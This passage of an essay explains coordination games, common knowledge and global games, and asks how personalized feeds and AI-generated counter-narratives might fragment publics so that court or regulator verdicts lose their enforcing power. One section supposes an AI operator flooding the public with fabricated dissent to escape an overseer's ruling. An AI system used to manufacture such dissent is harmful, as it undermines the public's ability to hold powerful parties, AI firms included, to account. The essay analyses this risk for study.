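# Fragmented information environments and the loss of shared common knowledge

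## How courts without force get obeyed

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists use the idea to explain how large numbers of people act together when nobody can order them to. It matters for law because many bodies that rule on the conduct of powerful parties cannot force them to comply. A constitutional court, for example, rules against a government that controls the police, the army and the treasury. Regulators and independent evaluators are often in a similar position with large companies, including those that run AI systems.

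An overseer, such as a court, issues a verdict when it publicly finds that a powerful party has broken a rule or crossed a limit. If it cannot enforce the verdict alone, it depends on officials to refuse to carry out the forbidden order, firms to stop doing business with that party, and lawyers and voters to withdraw their cooperation at the same time. This coordination-based enforcement works only if enough people treat the verdict as settled and expect enough others to do the same. Personalized feeds, AI-written answers and AI-generated counter-narratives (rival accounts that deny or discredit a verdict) might weaken that expectation by fragmenting what people see, what they believe, or what they think others have seen.

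In March 2007 Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, suspended the country's chief justice, Iftikhar Muhammad Chaudhry. Within days, according to The New Republic's *The Legal Professionals Planning to March Against Trump*, lawyers across the country had formed a movement, marching in their black coats and boycotting the courts. They had no weapons, but the legal system could not run normally without their labour, and they withheld it together. Chaudhry did not return to the bench for good until March 2009, after Musharraf had left office.

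### One sovereign and two groups of citizens

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) provides political science's standard model of why a ruler would respect limits. It treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. The model has a sovereign and two groups, A and B. The sovereign first decides whether to transgress by taking something the rules protect. A and B then decide simultaneously whether to challenge. A group loses something by challenging, whether or not the challenge succeeds, and the transgression fails only if both groups challenge.

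The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this structure into a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). In their game, the victim of a successful transgression loses 6 units and the sovereign gains 3, because confiscation destroys half of what it takes. The cost of challenging is c.

Suppose the sovereign transgresses against both groups, A and B, at once. If both challenge, each loses only c. If neither does, each loses 6. A group that challenges alone loses 6 + c. As long as c is below 6, "both challenge" and "neither challenges" are both equilibria, meaning that neither group gains by switching alone. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do. If A thinks B will challenge with probability q, A's expected loss from challenging is c + 6(1 − q), which is less than 6 only when q is greater than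 c/6. If c is 1, A needs to think the chance of B joining is more than one in six, and if c is 4, more than two in three.

A cleverer sovereign wrongs only one group. In Cason and Mui's version the sovereign takes from A and hands 1 of the 3 captured units to B. Measured against a world with no transgression, the two groups then face these payoffs:

| | B stays passive | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
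| **A stays passive** | A: −6, B: +1 | A: −6, B: 1 − c |
| **A challenges** | A: −6 − c, B: +1 | A: −c, B: −c |

B does better by staying passive whatever A does. A can work this out and sees no point in challenging alone, so A stays passive too, and the sovereign keeps 2 units. B would stay passive even without the bribe, because B would then get nothing by staying passive but lose c by helping.

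Weingast's remedy was to repeat the game, so that B might defend A today because A will defend B later. With the stakes above, suppose both groups challenge every transgression until one of them fails to. After that, nobody ever challenges again, and the sovereign takes 6 from each group in every round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to the next round relative to the present one. If B stays passive, it gains 1 unit now but loses 6δ/(1 − δ) later, while if it helps A, it loses c now. B therefore helps if 6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + c. With c at 1, this undemanding condition holds for any δ of one quarter or more. A sovereign who expects joint resistance leaves both groups alone out of self-interest, which makes the limit on the sovereign's power self-enforcing. But the bleak outcome, in which nobody challenges anything, is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

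The laboratory results are less encouraging than the algebra. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer in Cason and Mui's sessions, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. One reason is that leaders also targeted beneficiaries who had earlier challenged them, so a beneficiary who disliked the injustice still had reason to keep quiet. When the experimenters reshuffled the A and B labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often.

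In some sessions the two responders could privately signal to each other whether they intended to challenge. The signals were not binding, but they substantially reduced divide-and-conquer transgressions and coordinated resistance better than the record of past resistance did. If responders were purely selfish, the signals should have made no difference in a single round, because B's promise to help would not be credible. Cason and Mui explain the result by arguing that some people will pay to oppose a transgression against somebody else if they think the victim is likely enough to resist too. For such people, a transgression against only one responder is again a coordination problem, which a message can solve. Cason and Mui later ran the repeated game with groups in place of individuals and found the same rates of resistance and transgression, and communication helped there too. These experiments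 involved two responders who could communicate with each other. Millions of citizens cannot exchange private assurances, but a court may be able to supply a substitute.

### The court as alarm and as signal

The legal scholar David Law built a theory of judicial review, the power of courts to strike down government acts, on this foundation. In his account, the people are the principal and the government is their agent, with powers the people granted it on conditions written in a constitution. If the government takes more power than the people granted, they face two obstacles to a remedy.

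One obstacle is information, since people cannot react to an abuse they have not heard of. A reviewing court works like a fire alarm, giving the public an easy and reliable way to learn that the government has overstepped. The other obstacle is coordination. People who know that the government has broken the rules may still stay at home, because open opposition is dangerous to do alone. A ruling against the government is a public signal, meaning that it is conspicuous enough for people who hear of it to infer that others have heard of it too. A government that defies the court then risks facing many people at once, which is why it may obey a court that controls neither money nor troops.

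The two functions depend on news spreading in different ways. An alarm works even if people hear it one at a time, through separate channels, without knowing who else has heard it, but coordination fails under those conditions.

The people who need to coordinate may also be far fewer than the electorate. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, studied the administrators whom a government asks to carry out policies that violate rights. They argued that human rights laws can coordinate these officials' expectations of one another if the laws show which government actions are legitimate and everyone knows that everyone else knows the gist of them. Spending money to publicize such laws can therefore, on their analysis, change how far a government complies. A ruler may also want an overseer to exist. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem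 and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argued that even a strong leader needs a court or council of supporters to make promises believable. Supporters have little reason to trust the leader's promises if they cannot learn when one is broken and react together.

If obedience rests on expectations, as David Law's theory holds, a court should grow stronger when people follow an unpopular ruling, because everyone has just seen the court obeyed. Open and unpunished defiance should likewise weaken the next ruling. Lawyers often suppose, by contrast, that courts lose legitimacy whenever they issue unpopular decisions. Law's prediction is hard to test on court records alone, because judges who foresee defiance can avoid ruling. A long run of compliance might therefore reflect caution as much as strength.

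### Publicity and a single source of rulings

A court can coordinate people only if they look to it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, asked what features an institution needs for people to do so, and they began by separating law from the state. Ancient Athens had a substantial legal order but no specialized enforcement agency. They also cite medieval Iceland and gold-rush California before statehood. In places like these, ordinary people punished violations themselves by withdrawing cooperation or damaging the violator's reputation.

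Punishment of this kind requires that people have a reason to take part and that they punish the same things. Hadfield and Weingast address the second requirement with a "classification institution", an identifiable person or organization that labels conduct as lawful or unlawful, punishable or not. In their model, the arrangement lasts only if the institution has certain legal attributes, including stability, openness, universality and clarity. Universality matters for participation because people have little reason to take on the burden of defending others under a scheme that would never protect them.

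The sovereign game shows what goes wrong when a ruling is not public. Suppose the court rules that the sovereign has wronged A. If only A's members learn of the ruling, A challenges alone. If B also learns of it but A cannot know this, A must guess at q, and it stays passive if its guess falls below the threshold, even though both groups know about the ruling.

Joint action can also fail when two bodies claim the right to decide and people do not agree on which is final. Suppose one finds a violation and the other finds none. Group A follows the body that favours it, and group B has a respectable reason to follow the other. Even if both rulings are public, neither group can tell from them what the other will treat as settled. A sovereign who cannot silence a court might therefore do nearly as well by setting up a rival. Having many courts is not a problem if people agree on which one has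 the final say.

Written constitutions are an attempt to settle such matters in advance. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argued that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics and give citizens focal points for coordinating against officials who violate it. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. That figure fits the claim that self-enforcement is difficult, though constitutions also end for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as invasion. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) applies the argument to rule by algorithm, holding that a legal right of resistance lowers the threshold for coordination because the law then specifies when, where and how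 people may resist.

Hadfield and Weingast say they cannot yet explain how to build a legal order where none exists. They describe legal order as an equilibrium, which can be easier to lose than to create.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

A football game can help define several ideas used so far. Ten friends play every Thursday on the same pitch. One week the organizer finds the gate locked, picks another pitch across town, and texts each of the other players separately. All ten now know the new location. This is mutual knowledge, which means everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. Ana, one of the players, wonders whether the rest got the text or are heading to the old gate. Her guess about what they know and will do is a second-order belief. She uses it to decide where to go because she doesn't want to end up alone on a pitch.

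If the organizer had posted in the group chat, where each player can see that all the others have read the message, the new location would have been common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis, who analysed the idea in 1969, explained how people with finite minds can reach common knowledge. They need some state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds, and that indicates to everyone both the fact in question and that everyone has reason to believe the state of affairs holds. The message's appearance in the group chat is such a state of affairs, so the players only need to look at the chat and don't have to work through "she knows that he knows" step by step.

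The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. His definition starts with the true state of the world and adds every state that at least one person cannot tell apart from it, then every state that someone cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on until there are no more to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the resulting set. The separate texts do not create common knowledge, because Ana cannot rule out a state in which Ben's text never arrived, and in that state Ben cannot rule out one in which the game is at the usual place. Real publics never meet this standard perfectly, but theorists have a workable approximation called common p-belief, in which each level of belief need only hold with probability at least p.

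Now suppose the players hear that the gate is locked but get no message about a new pitch. Most of them might still go to the pitch they used the last time this happened, even if a better one is available. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such outcomes in 1960 and called them focal points. People pick them because each expects the others to pick them. A verdict can work the same way, and people who think the court got it wrong may still act on it because they expect everyone else to.

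### Three ways for a public to fragment

A public can fragment in exposure, when some people see the verdict and others see a different version or none. It can fragment in belief, when everyone has seen the verdict but people disagree about whether it is true or whether the overseer is honest. It can also fragment in second-order belief, when people disagree or are mistaken about what others have seen, what they have accepted and what they will do.

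Seeing the same news, agreeing about it, and knowing that others agree do not have to go together. A whole country may watch the same announcement of a verdict and split bitterly over whether the judges were corrupt. People may also get the news from many different feeds and nearly all accept the verdict. Or almost everyone may have seen the verdict and accepted it, while each person thinks most of the others are unaware of it or hostile to it. In that last case, a poll would find broad agreement, but nobody would act on it.

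In the sovereign game, joint action depends directly on q, a second-order belief. This suggests that the third kind of fragmentation does the most immediate damage, but the other two also do harm. A group that has never heard of a verdict cannot act on it, and a group that thinks the verdict is fraudulent may not regard the sovereign's conduct as a transgression. Both also give everyone else reason to lower their estimate of q.

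AI could affect any of the three kinds of fragmentation. Personalization might fragment exposure while people still assume, correctly, that big news reaches everybody. A flood of fabricated dissent might leave exposure and private belief nearly unchanged and alter only what people think their neighbours believe. An operator (the company, government or person that runs an AI system) might want that effect if a court ruled against it. The operator would only need to prevent convergence, the state in which enough people accept a verdict, and expect enough others to act on it, for joint action to start. It could do this without convincing the public that the verdict was wrong. Which of the three kinds of fragmentation must coordination-based enforcement avoid, and which of them does AI change?

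## Why joint resistance needs a public signal

In the sovereign game, the outcome depended on q, one group's guess about whether the other would join, but the game doesn't explain where that guess comes from. Economists who study currency attacks, bank runs and revolutions use a model that does, called a regime-change game. It replaces Weingast's two groups with many citizens who each decide alone whether to resist a ruler.

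A citizen who resists loses t, which is between 0 and 1, whatever happens, and gains 1 if the ruler backs down. A citizen who stays at home gets 0. The ruler backs down if the share of citizens who resist is at least θ, so θ measures the ruler's strength. A ruler with a θ of 0.9, for example, holds out until nine in ten citizens resist. A citizen who thinks the ruler will back down with probability q expects to gain q − t by resisting, and so resists if q is at least t.

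Suppose first that θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. If everyone expects everyone else to resist, they all resist, the ruler backs down and each citizen gains 1 − t. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, nobody resists, because a lone resister would lose t and achieve nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria for every θ in this range (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007, *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*). This implies that a ruler who backs down only if 90% of the public resists is in principle as vulnerable as one who backs down at 10%, which is hard to believe.

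### One cutoff when information is private

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that this indeterminacy depends on common knowledge. In their "global games", each player has a private estimate of the situation, equal to the truth plus a random error, and cannot see anyone else's. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) surveys the large literature that followed. In the regime-change game, there is exactly one equilibrium if citizens have private estimates of θ but no shared information about it.

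A chain of eliminations shows why. Suppose t is 0.6 and the estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1. If all other citizens were sure to resist, whatever their estimates, any ruler with a θ up to 1 would back down. Even then, a citizen whose estimate is above about 0.97 stays at home, because the chance that θ is 1 or less is below 0.6. With those citizens at home, rulers with a θ above about 0.86 survive. Citizens with estimates above about 0.84 can work this out, so they stay at home too, and rulers above about 0.77 survive. The next round of the same reasoning lowers that cutoff to about 0.69, and further rounds lower it again.

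The same reasoning works upwards from the most pessimistic assumption, that nobody else will resist. A ruler with a θ below 0 would fall even if nobody resisted, so citizens with estimates a little below 0 resist. Their resistance is enough to bring down rulers with a θ of up to about 0.10. Citizens with slightly higher estimates now have reason to join, which brings down rulers up to 0.17, then 0.22. The two sequences meet at 0.4, so rulers weaker than that fall and stronger ones survive.

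There is a short way to find the meeting point. Take the citizen whose estimate puts them exactly on the line between resisting and staying at home. This citizen has no idea whether their estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so every possible share of citizens with lower estimates seems equally likely. Those are the citizens who resist. If the cutoff is θ\*, the ruler backs down when that share is at least θ\*, which has probability 1 − θ\*. The citizen on the line is indifferent only if this probability equals t, so:

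θ\* = 1 − t

The formula holds however small the errors are. Even if each citizen knew θ to within a thousandth, there would still be only one equilibrium, because each would remain unsure which side of the line others were on. Angeletos and colleagues show that as the errors shrink, nearly everyone resists a ruler just below the cutoff and nearly nobody resists one just above it. Having a single predicted outcome also makes the model easier to fit to data, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses this to build a statistical model of coups.

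Consider a ruler who backs down if half the public resists, so that θ is 0.5:

| Cost of resisting (t) | Cutoff (1 − t) | If θ is common knowledge | If citizens have only private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Resistance or none | No successful resistance |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Resistance or none | Successful resistance |

The loss of common knowledge makes the ruler safe when the penalty for resisting, t, is 0.6, but brings the ruler down when t is 0.3. At the lower penalty, it removes the equilibrium in which everyone stays at home for fear that everyone else will. The ruler gains from a public without shared information only if θ + t is greater than 1, where θ is the ruler's strength. A weak ruler whose opponents risk little would do better if everyone watched the same channel and could see that nobody is resisting.

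### What a public signal adds

Both equilibria can return if citizens also share some information about θ, such as an announcement that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Whether they do depends on how accurate the shared information is compared with citizens' private information. A court ruling might serve as such an announcement if people take it as evidence that officials will hesitate to carry out the ruler's orders.

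Angeletos and colleagues prove that a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if β is at least α²/(2π), where α is the precision of the shared information and β is the precision of the private estimates. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If the shared information has a typical error of 0.1, private estimates need a typical error of about 0.025 or less. If the shared error falls to 0.05, the private error has to fall to about 0.006. Each time the shared error halves, the private error must fall to a quarter of its previous level to keep the outcome unique. Few citizens can have private information that good about how much resistance a government can withstand, so a clear public signal should usually be enough to make both outcomes possible again.

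That judgement depends on quantities nobody has measured. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) cited the criticism that the approach's results depend on the relative precision of signals, and that theorists may not know what those signals are in real life. They also noted that people produce public information as they act. Market prices, for example, can restore multiple equilibria without any announcement.

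Even where the equilibrium stays unique, a public signal moves people more than its content warrants. In their earlier survey, Morris and Shin measured this effect in a similar game, in which each investor gains more if others invest. Their "publicity multiplier" is how far an investor's private estimate would have to move to cancel out a change in the public signal, divided by how far it would have to move if the investor cared only about the facts. By their formula, if public and private signals both have a typical error of 1, the multiplier peaks at about 2. If both errors are 0.5, it peaks at about 4.7, and when they fall to about 0.33, the game again has multiple equilibria.

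*The Social Value of Public Information When Not Everyone is Privately Informed* (Chan, 2021) finds a related effect among people who want to be right and also want to match the average. Suppose they care equally about both goals, and public and private information are equally accurate. Someone who cared only about being right would put half the weight on the public signal, but if everyone has both kinds of information, each person puts two thirds on it. If only half of them have private information, those who have it put about 71% on the public signal, because they know the others have nothing else to go on. A ruling may therefore be a stronger focal point among people who follow politics little, if it reaches them and others know it does.

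### Why private confirmation may not be enough

People who lack a public signal might try to build one privately, by passing on the news and confirming receipt. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives a well-known example in which this fails. Two players each choose A or B. Both do best by choosing A in normal times and B in unusual times, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than each would have gained if both had correctly chosen B. Only one player learns whether the times are normal.

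In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and times are normal with probability 0.51. Only Lizzi learns directly whether times are normal. In unusual times, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

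Let ε be 1%. If Joanna has received nothing, she calculates that the probability of normal times is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or about 99%, and chooses A. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or Joanna's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, at about 50.25%, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. Lizzi therefore thinks Joanna has probably received nothing and will choose A, which makes B too risky for Lizzi. If Joanna has received one message but no reply to her confirmation, she reasons the same way about Lizzi. The argument repeats at every step, so the players choose A even after a hundred messages.

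It is hard to imagine real people behaving like this after a hundred confirmations, and Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. The result also depends on how much a player loses by acting alone. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna instead have the payoffs of the regime-change game, where both must act to succeed and acting takes t = 0.3 off a player's payoff. After one unanswered message, Lizzi thinks there is a 49.75% chance that Joanna received it. This is well above 0.3, so there is an equilibrium in which both act once the first message has arrived. Private messages can therefore support joint action when t is low, but in this two-person game they no longer do so once t rises above roughly one half.

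*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the email game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Several audiences, each with its own channel, could be in that position, because each would know what its own members had heard but not what the others had.

### Common p-belief

The standard way to relax common knowledge is common p-belief, which requires a probability of at least p, instead of certainty, at each level of belief. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed how to check for it without going through the levels one at a time.

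An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p. Suppose that whenever the main evening bulletin reports a ruling against the government, every citizen is at least 90% sure that the bulletin reported it. The broadcast is then 0.9-evident, and once it airs the ruling is common 0.9-belief, even if some people were out or had broken televisions.

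How high p must be depends on what people stand to lose. Morris and Shin's general rule is that an equilibrium can survive wherever the payoffs are common p-belief, if each player's part in it is still their best choice when they assign probability p to the others playing theirs. In the regime-change game, resisting is the best choice from probability t upwards, where t is what resisters stand to lose, so p only needs to reach t. If t is 0.4, people can coordinate even when their shared belief is quite weak, as long as it holds at every level of belief about others' beliefs.

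Private signals cannot push p very high. In the two-player game that Morris and Shin use, if players have only private estimates, it is never common p-belief that θ exceeds a given level, for any p above one half. This is because a player whose estimate is exactly at that level thinks the other player's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. More levels of near-certainty do not help. In Carlsson and van Damme's investment game, where a higher θ makes investing more attractive, two players who knew θ was above 0.2 could sensibly both invest. Suppose both have estimates of 0.4 with a typical error of 0.006. Each is 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure, and so on for ten levels. Yet in the only equilibrium neither invests, because 0.4 is below that game's cutoff of 0.5.

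### A ruling that reaches 80% of the public

So far, citizens have been unsure how strong the ruler is. After a court ruling, they may be more unsure about who has heard it than about the ruler's strength. Suppose a court rules against a ruler who will back down if half the public resists. Resisting lowers a person's payoff by 0.4. The ruling reaches 80% of the public, and only those people will consider resisting.

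In one country it reaches them through a broadcast whose audience everyone knows. If all the viewers resist, turnout is 80%, the ruler backs down and each viewer gains 0.6, so a viewer who expects the others to resist should resist too. The viewers might still all stay at home, since that is also an equilibrium, but they have the information they need to resist together.

In another country the ruling reaches the same 80% through individual feeds. Each reader sees it but cannot tell who else has, and gives only a 30% chance that it reached at least half the public. Even if everyone who saw it were certain to resist, each reader would put the chance of success at 0.3, and the expected payoff would be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Readers therefore stay at home, and the ruler is safe. The two publics have had the same exposure to the ruling and may agree about it equally, so they differ only in their second-order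 beliefs.

Telling one reader the true figure would change little. She would know that the ruling had reached 80% of the public, but she would also know that the other readers put the chance at 30% and were staying home. If she resisted, she would lose 0.4. The correction helps only if readers can see that the others have received it too, so that each thinks there is at least a 40% chance that enough others will act.

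The broadcast in this example works even though it misses a fifth of the public. Economists call such an announcement partially public, and Chan describes earlier models in which an announcement influences behaviour less when its audience is smaller. The feed readers have a different problem, which is that they don't know how many people the message reached.

### Do personalized media leave only silence?

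*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) uses global games to help explain why capitalism has outlived so many predictions of its end. One of its explanations is that personalized feeds have replaced the city square and the single broadcast channel. Ova assumes that personalized media contain no public signal about how discontented people are, and draws the strong conclusion that protest follows the private-information version of the game, where the whole range of θ in which coordination used to be possible "goes quiet" and nobody attacks except at extreme values.

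The paper's own cutoff contradicts this. Private information leaves one equilibrium, in which people successfully resist every ruler with a θ below 1 − t. Ova illustrates the result with t at 0.5, so people revolt in half of the range where they supposedly stay quiet. With t at 0.3 and θ at 0.5, as in the table above, losing the public signal guarantees that resistance succeeds. Ova's conclusion is close to right only if t is close to 1. That may be a fair assumption where protesters risk prison or death, but it is less obviously fair for a lawyer who boycotts a court or a company that declines a government contract.

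Ova also cites Rubinstein for the claim that no finite series of private confirmations can support the risky action. This is true only if the penalty for acting alone is large enough, as the email game with a penalty of 0.3 shows.

Ova anticipates part of this difficulty by separating connectivity, which is access that makes it easier to learn that others are acting, from curation, which replaces content that everyone sees with feeds that nobody else can observe. The argument needs this distinction because the evidence suggests that connectivity helps people mobilize. In work Ova cites, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the spread of social media increased protest participation in Russia, and Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile coverage increased mobilization during economic downturns in Africa.

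In the model, connectivity lowers t, the cost of resisting, and curation removes the public signal. Take the ruler with a θ of 0.5, when resisting costs 0.6 and a public signal makes either outcome possible. If a platform removes the signal and lowers the cost to 0.55, the cutoff is 0.45 and the ruler is safe. If it lowers the cost to 0.3 instead, the ruler falls for certain. The same amount of curation can therefore protect or ruin the ruler, depending on how much connectivity comes with it. Ova concedes that the sign of the overall effect is "theoretically ambiguous", which is more defensible than the position in the paper's introduction.

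The assumption that there is no public signal also needs evidence. Ova treats the protests of 2019–24 in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh as a stress test, and argues that turnouts were large because crowds in physical squares briefly restored a public signal. If so, people who got their news from feeds still had access to public signals.

Feeds may even make information more alike among some groups. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) note that algorithms often show the same content to people with similar traits, and suggest that this arguably helped cause the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. They show that the effect on joint action depends on how similarity is defined. In their example, two depositors each get good, middling or bad news about a bank, and the largest possible run requires those with middling news to withdraw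 their money. The depositors' news can become more correlated while someone with middling news becomes more likely to be paired with someone who has good news, which makes a run harder to sustain. Joint action becomes easier when each person, given what they have seen, thinks it more likely that others have seen the same thing. They prove that in a standard class of coordination games, an increase in this kind of similarity always enlarges the set of equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy.

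### Learning from failed attempts

In the analysis so far, citizens have one chance to resist, but real publics can try again. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, citizens can resist in any number of periods while their private information about θ improves. The first period has a single outcome, as before. If the ruler survives it, everyone knows this and can infer that the ruler is stronger than the first cutoff. An equilibrium with no further attempts therefore always exists, which fits David Law's prediction that open defiance weakens a court's next ruling.

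The equilibrium with only one attempt may not be the only equilibrium. As citizens' private estimates of the ruler's strength become more accurate, the failed attempt discourages them less. If they began with a sufficiently high opinion of the ruler's strength, a second attempt eventually becomes possible, and then further ones, with the number and timing of attempts differing between equilibria. The country can move between quiet phases, when no attempt is possible, and tense phases, when one may or may not happen, even if the ruler's strength never changes. If citizens began by thinking the ruler weak enough, there is no second attempt.

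Ova acknowledges this objection, which is a real one because several outcomes are now possible without any announcement. But this helps citizens less than it first appears to. When citizens initially think highly enough of the ruler, a ruler whose strength, θ, is above the limiting cutoff of 1 − t survives in every equilibrium the paper studies. With θ at 0.5 and t at 0.6, repeated attempts based on private information alone never succeed. With t at 0.3, a ruler who survived the first attempt because citizens overrated him may fall to a later one. Fresh public news in each period has a larger effect. It always produces multiple equilibria, and for any θ between 0 and 1, news that makes the ruler look weak enough creates an equilibrium in which he falls.

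Citizens can also learn by watching each other. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each person gets a private signal of how far turnout is above or below what is needed. Multiple equilibria return if the precision of that signal is above 2π, meaning a typical error below about 0.4, or 40 percentage points of the population. A rough private view of the crowd can therefore partly substitute for a public signal. Ova answers that feeds make individual acts of protest more visible but hide who else is seeing the same thing.

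### When people would rather leave it to others

In the regime-change game, only people who resist can receive the benefit of 1. This simplifies the mathematics, but if a ruling restores press freedom, people who stayed at home benefit too. Suppose everyone receives a share s of the benefit when the ruler backs down, whether or not they resisted. A citizen whose choice doesn't affect the outcome expects q − t from resisting and qs from staying at home, and so resists only if q is at least t/(1 − s).

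With t at 0.4 and s at 0.5, citizens need to be 80% confident of success instead of 40%. The broadcast viewers could still act, since they know how many people heard the ruling and can expect them to turn out. If s is above 0.6, the required confidence is more than 100%, so nobody resists even if the ruling and its reach are common knowledge.

Publicity could even make matters worse. Half the public has to resist and 80% have heard the ruling, so a viewer who expects most of the others to resist may decide that she isn't needed. Basak and colleagues find that in congestion games, where people prefer to do what others are not doing, more similar information shrinks the set of equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy. Collective action combines this incentive with an incentive to join in, and in a companion paper they work out when similar information helps collective action and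 when it hinders it. The danger is probably smaller for verdicts that give people a personal reason to comply. For example, an official who could later be prosecuted for carrying out an unlawful order cannot leave it to colleagues to refuse.

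## Evidence that publicity itself changes behaviour

Game theory predicts that people will act differently on the same news depending on whether they know that others have received it. To test this, researchers must give two groups identical information and vary only how publicly they receive it. A few experiments come close to this design, but studies of protest compare places that also differ in other ways, and most research on courts varies what people hear about a ruling rather than how publicly they hear it.

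### Ceremonies and the price of a large audience

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argued that ceremonies, rallies and media events matter partly because they create common knowledge. People at a royal procession see the ruler and also see everyone else watching. Chwe explained some otherwise puzzling features of ritual in the same way. When a speaker repeats a phrase, each listener can be more confident that the others heard it. In a group dance, each dancer can tell that the rest are paying attention, because the pattern breaks down as soon as someone stops.

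Other explanations, such as the emotion of being in a crowd, also fit these examples. Chwe's numerical evidence comes from television advertising. Some products, such as a film that everyone will be talking about, are worth more to a buyer if other people buy them too. Companies that sell such products should want to advertise to viewers who know that many others are watching. The great majority of advertisements during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, were for such products.

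Chwe found a similar pattern in prime-time television. Advertising cost more per viewer on popular programmes, and companies selling these "coordination problem" goods tended to advertise there despite the higher price. An advertiser might also pay extra because a hit show has richer viewers or reaches people who watch little else, so the analysis accounted for audience demographics and the number of people a campaign reached over four weeks. Even so, the prices are evidence of what advertisers believed about buyers, and buyers might have behaved the same way if no one else had seen the advertisement.

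Chwe also applied the idea to friendship networks. News travels slowly through a close-knit group because friends keep repeating it to one another, yet studies often find that such groups are better at acting together. Chwe's explanation was that if your friends know each other, you have a better idea of what each has heard. A network that spreads a verdict quickly may therefore be poor at making it common knowledge.

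### Loudspeakers and messengers in the laboratory

In 2014 the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a more direct test. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) explains that they wanted to study cooperation that benefits both people, which had received little attention. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together.

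Thomas and colleagues varied how pairs of participants learned what each option paid. Either each partner found out separately, a messenger told both, or a loudspeaker announced it. More participants risked cooperating after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition. The loudspeaker added no information about the payoffs, so the difference must come from what participants thought their partner knew, or from a more direct response to a public announcement.

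De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that animals can coordinate without thinking about what others know. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. The researchers therefore asked people directly what they would infer. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two characters and an event, such as a car crash in front of a shared garden. In some stories the characters saw it together, and in others one learned of it privately. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how certain they were that a character held beliefs such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and longer versions with up to six layers.

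When both characters had witnessed the event together, average certainty fell only from 76 at two layers to 73 at six. Participants also judged a sentence with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow. In a second study, which used animated videos, 89.5% thought a character who had seen a public event was justified in believing the 18-layer sentence, compared with 17.5% when each character had seen the event privately. People seem to treat witnessing an event openly as enough reason to assume any number of layers, much as David Lewis proposed.

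They also made mistakes. In the private videos, neither character could know what the other had seen, but participants still gave the layered beliefs an average certainty of 30 to 36. If people make the same mistake about news, someone who reads about a verdict alone on a phone may assume that others know about it too. Personalized feeds would then do less damage to joint action than a model that assumes perfectly careful reasoners implies. The same mistake could also lead people to act because they expect others to join them, and then find themselves acting alone. Both studies were small and asked about fictional characters with nothing at stake.

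### A soap opera heard alone or with the village

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, made the comparison outside the laboratory. In 2013 Arias worked with UNESCO in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. A local organization helped produce a 57-minute audio soap opera to discourage violence against women, in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent.

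The village had no radio station, but it had a loudspeaker on top of the town hall. Because of steep slopes, some homes couldn't hear it clearly. Within the loudspeaker's range, Arias randomly invited some households to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while their neighbours could hear the same broadcast from home. Outside its range, randomly chosen households received the programme on a CD, and the people who delivered it hinted that nobody else was getting one. The other households out of range received nothing.

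Over the following days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The table compares people invited to the cafeteria with people who received the CD. The first three differences are in standard deviations of the CD group's answers, and the others are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Difference, cafeteria invitation minus CD |
|---|---|
| Says violence against women happens in the village | +0.33 to +0.35 |
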